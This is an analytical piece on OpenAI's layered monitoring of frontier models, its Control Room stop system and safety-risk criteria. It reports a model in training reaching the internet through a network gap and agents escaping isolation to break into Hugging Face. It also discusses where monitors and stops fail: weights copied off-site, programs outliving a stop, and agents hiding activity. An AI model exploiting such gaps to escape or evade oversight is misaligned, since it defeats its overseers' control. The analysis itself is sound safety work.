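OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring, followed by human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, simple classifiers scan a model's internal activity, another model reviews the reasoning and tool use that they flag, and an investigative agent then reconstructs suspicious cases. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* adds that, for sensitive work, a last automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

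Four layers of monitoring do not act as four barriers, because each layer mostly checks what the previous one passed on. Later layers reduce false alarms and save computing power, but they cannot catch most of the breaches that an earlier layer misses. If three successive layers each pass on 99 per cent of the real breaches they receive, people are alerted to only about 97 per cent of all real breaches.

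OpenAI partly compensates by sending the next layer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the classifiers mark as harmless. Activity from its most advanced training runs and its internal coding work goes straight to the reviewing model. The company estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

#### Deciding and stopping

In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

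An incident on 20 September tested this procedure. A model in training reached the internet through a gap in its network restrictions. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

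OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop system of the same name, which the company introduced in November. Every research job receives an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A stop order cuts the job off from further model output within 35 seconds, without relying on the job's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room denies all requests if it breaks down. This is good design, because a breakdown then interrupts research instead of leaving a dangerous run with no way to stop it.

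The 35 seconds are less than 0.5% of the delay in September. Control Room could still have greatly shortened that delay, because a monitoring system can send the stop order itself. If the order has to wait for an unsure person, the extra speed makes almost no difference.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system and how many false alerts led to a stop. OpenAI could supply some of this evidence fairly easily. By the rule of three, 3,000 successful stops of harmless jobs would support a failure rate below one in 1,000. These tests would not show whether the switch works against a model that has already interfered with it.

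#### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the agents in that time.

The result is encouraging because 30 hours is a large margin, even if staff take several hours to decide. Gaps in monitoring also contributed to the original failure. Diario TI reports that the incident began in tests where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, and the company has since extended them to all tests of its most capable models.

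But the replay tested the monitors on the incident that had prompted OpenAI to improve them. The recorded agents also could not react to being watched, as live agents might by hiding their activity or speeding up. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. Even if the replay and the September alert both count as fair trials, two successes are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with monitors that miss up to 78 per cent of breaches. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

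#### What a stop cannot reach

Control Room stops a model that runs on OpenAI's own research computers. CIOL points out that the underlying research process may continue after a stop, although it gets no more output from the model. A program that the model has already started elsewhere could also keep running, and a copy of the weights on someone else's machine would not need Control Room's permission to run. The 35-second figure therefore measures how quickly OpenAI can end a breach while the model is still inside the company, and provides no evidence about recall after the weights have left.

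A developer can also give itself more time to respond by limiting the speed of outgoing connections. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to leave at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A response that takes an hour would be in time only on the slower connection.

Escapes happen when a response is unusually slow, so the average response time is not enough to judge a barrier. Suppose response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour. If a system needs nine hours to get beyond recall, about one response in 8,000 is too slow. To reduce that to one in a billion, getting beyond recall would have to take almost 21 hours. Long delays are probably more common in practice, since holidays, confusion and disabled alarms can each add days.

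### How the choice of criterion changes the design

A numerical target lets a developer choose between better barriers and fewer breaches. The table compares some options for an industry with a million runs and ten breaches a year. It assumes that one system of barriers fails once in 10,000 breaches, that two different systems fail together once in a million breaches, and that breaches fall in proportion to runs. It also assumes that removing the live internet connection makes breaches 1,000 times rarer.

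| Design | Breaches per year | Barriers fail | Irreversible escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system of barriers | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Two different systems | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Two systems, 1,000 runs a year | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million years |
| Two systems, no live connection | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million years |
| No runs | 0 | – | none from these developers |

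Better barriers alone do not meet the target of one in 100 million. The third design meets it, but only by cutting the number of runs by 99.9 per cent. The fourth keeps all the runs, so it is much better if the assumption about disconnection holds.

That assumption is doubtful. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face incident so that its most advanced models train behind several layers of isolation, without live internet access. The September model still found a way to the internet through a configuration error. Disconnection is therefore another barrier that can fail, and its failures may share causes with those of the other barriers.

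Isolation also suits training and testing better than everyday work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* relies on isolated environments during research, but on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model inside the company. At that stage, employees can give models access to the wider internet, internal messages and code, and this access is much of what makes the models useful.

#### A cut-off

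A cut-off like Hong Kong's, where the limit becomes much stricter above 1,000 deaths, leads to a different design. A chemical company can avoid the stricter limit by storing so little gas that even its worst accident would kill fewer than 1,000 people. The equivalent for AI is to use models too weak to cause a global disaster if they escape.

Many tasks don't need the most capable model. In the earlier example, one breach in 100 involved a highly capable system, and that breach accounted for 99 per cent of the escape frequency. Moving 99 per cent of that system's work to weaker models would reduce the escape frequency about fiftyfold, with the same number of runs. But a developer has to know what a model could do after an escape, and has a strong incentive to classify its best model as just below the cut-off.

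#### ALARP alone

If ALARP were the only rule, monitoring that adds 20 per cent to computing costs would be hard to refuse, especially since OpenAI already pays for it. Developers would probably end up with limited connections, regular stop drills and two different systems of barriers.

But ALARP alone does not require a developer to stop if the remaining risk is high. Suppose a developer has adopted every practicable measure and still expects an escape once in 1,000 years. If one escape in ten kills everyone, the extinction frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year, which is Britain's ceiling for individual risk to the public. A developer that expected escapes slightly more often would exceed that ceiling and could continue, unless the regulator also set a limit.

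#### Zero tolerance

Zero tolerance means not running a dangerous system until someone shows that its barriers are strong enough, and OpenAI has temporarily done this. In August it held its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and after the September incident it stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. These pauses show that a developer can stop when it is worried, but without a stated limit, outsiders cannot tell how much safer the systems had to become before work resumed.

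A pause also leaves the finished models on the developer's computers. Someone could steal the weights and run them without the developer's barriers, so a developer that wants to rule out escape entirely has to pause before it trains the model.
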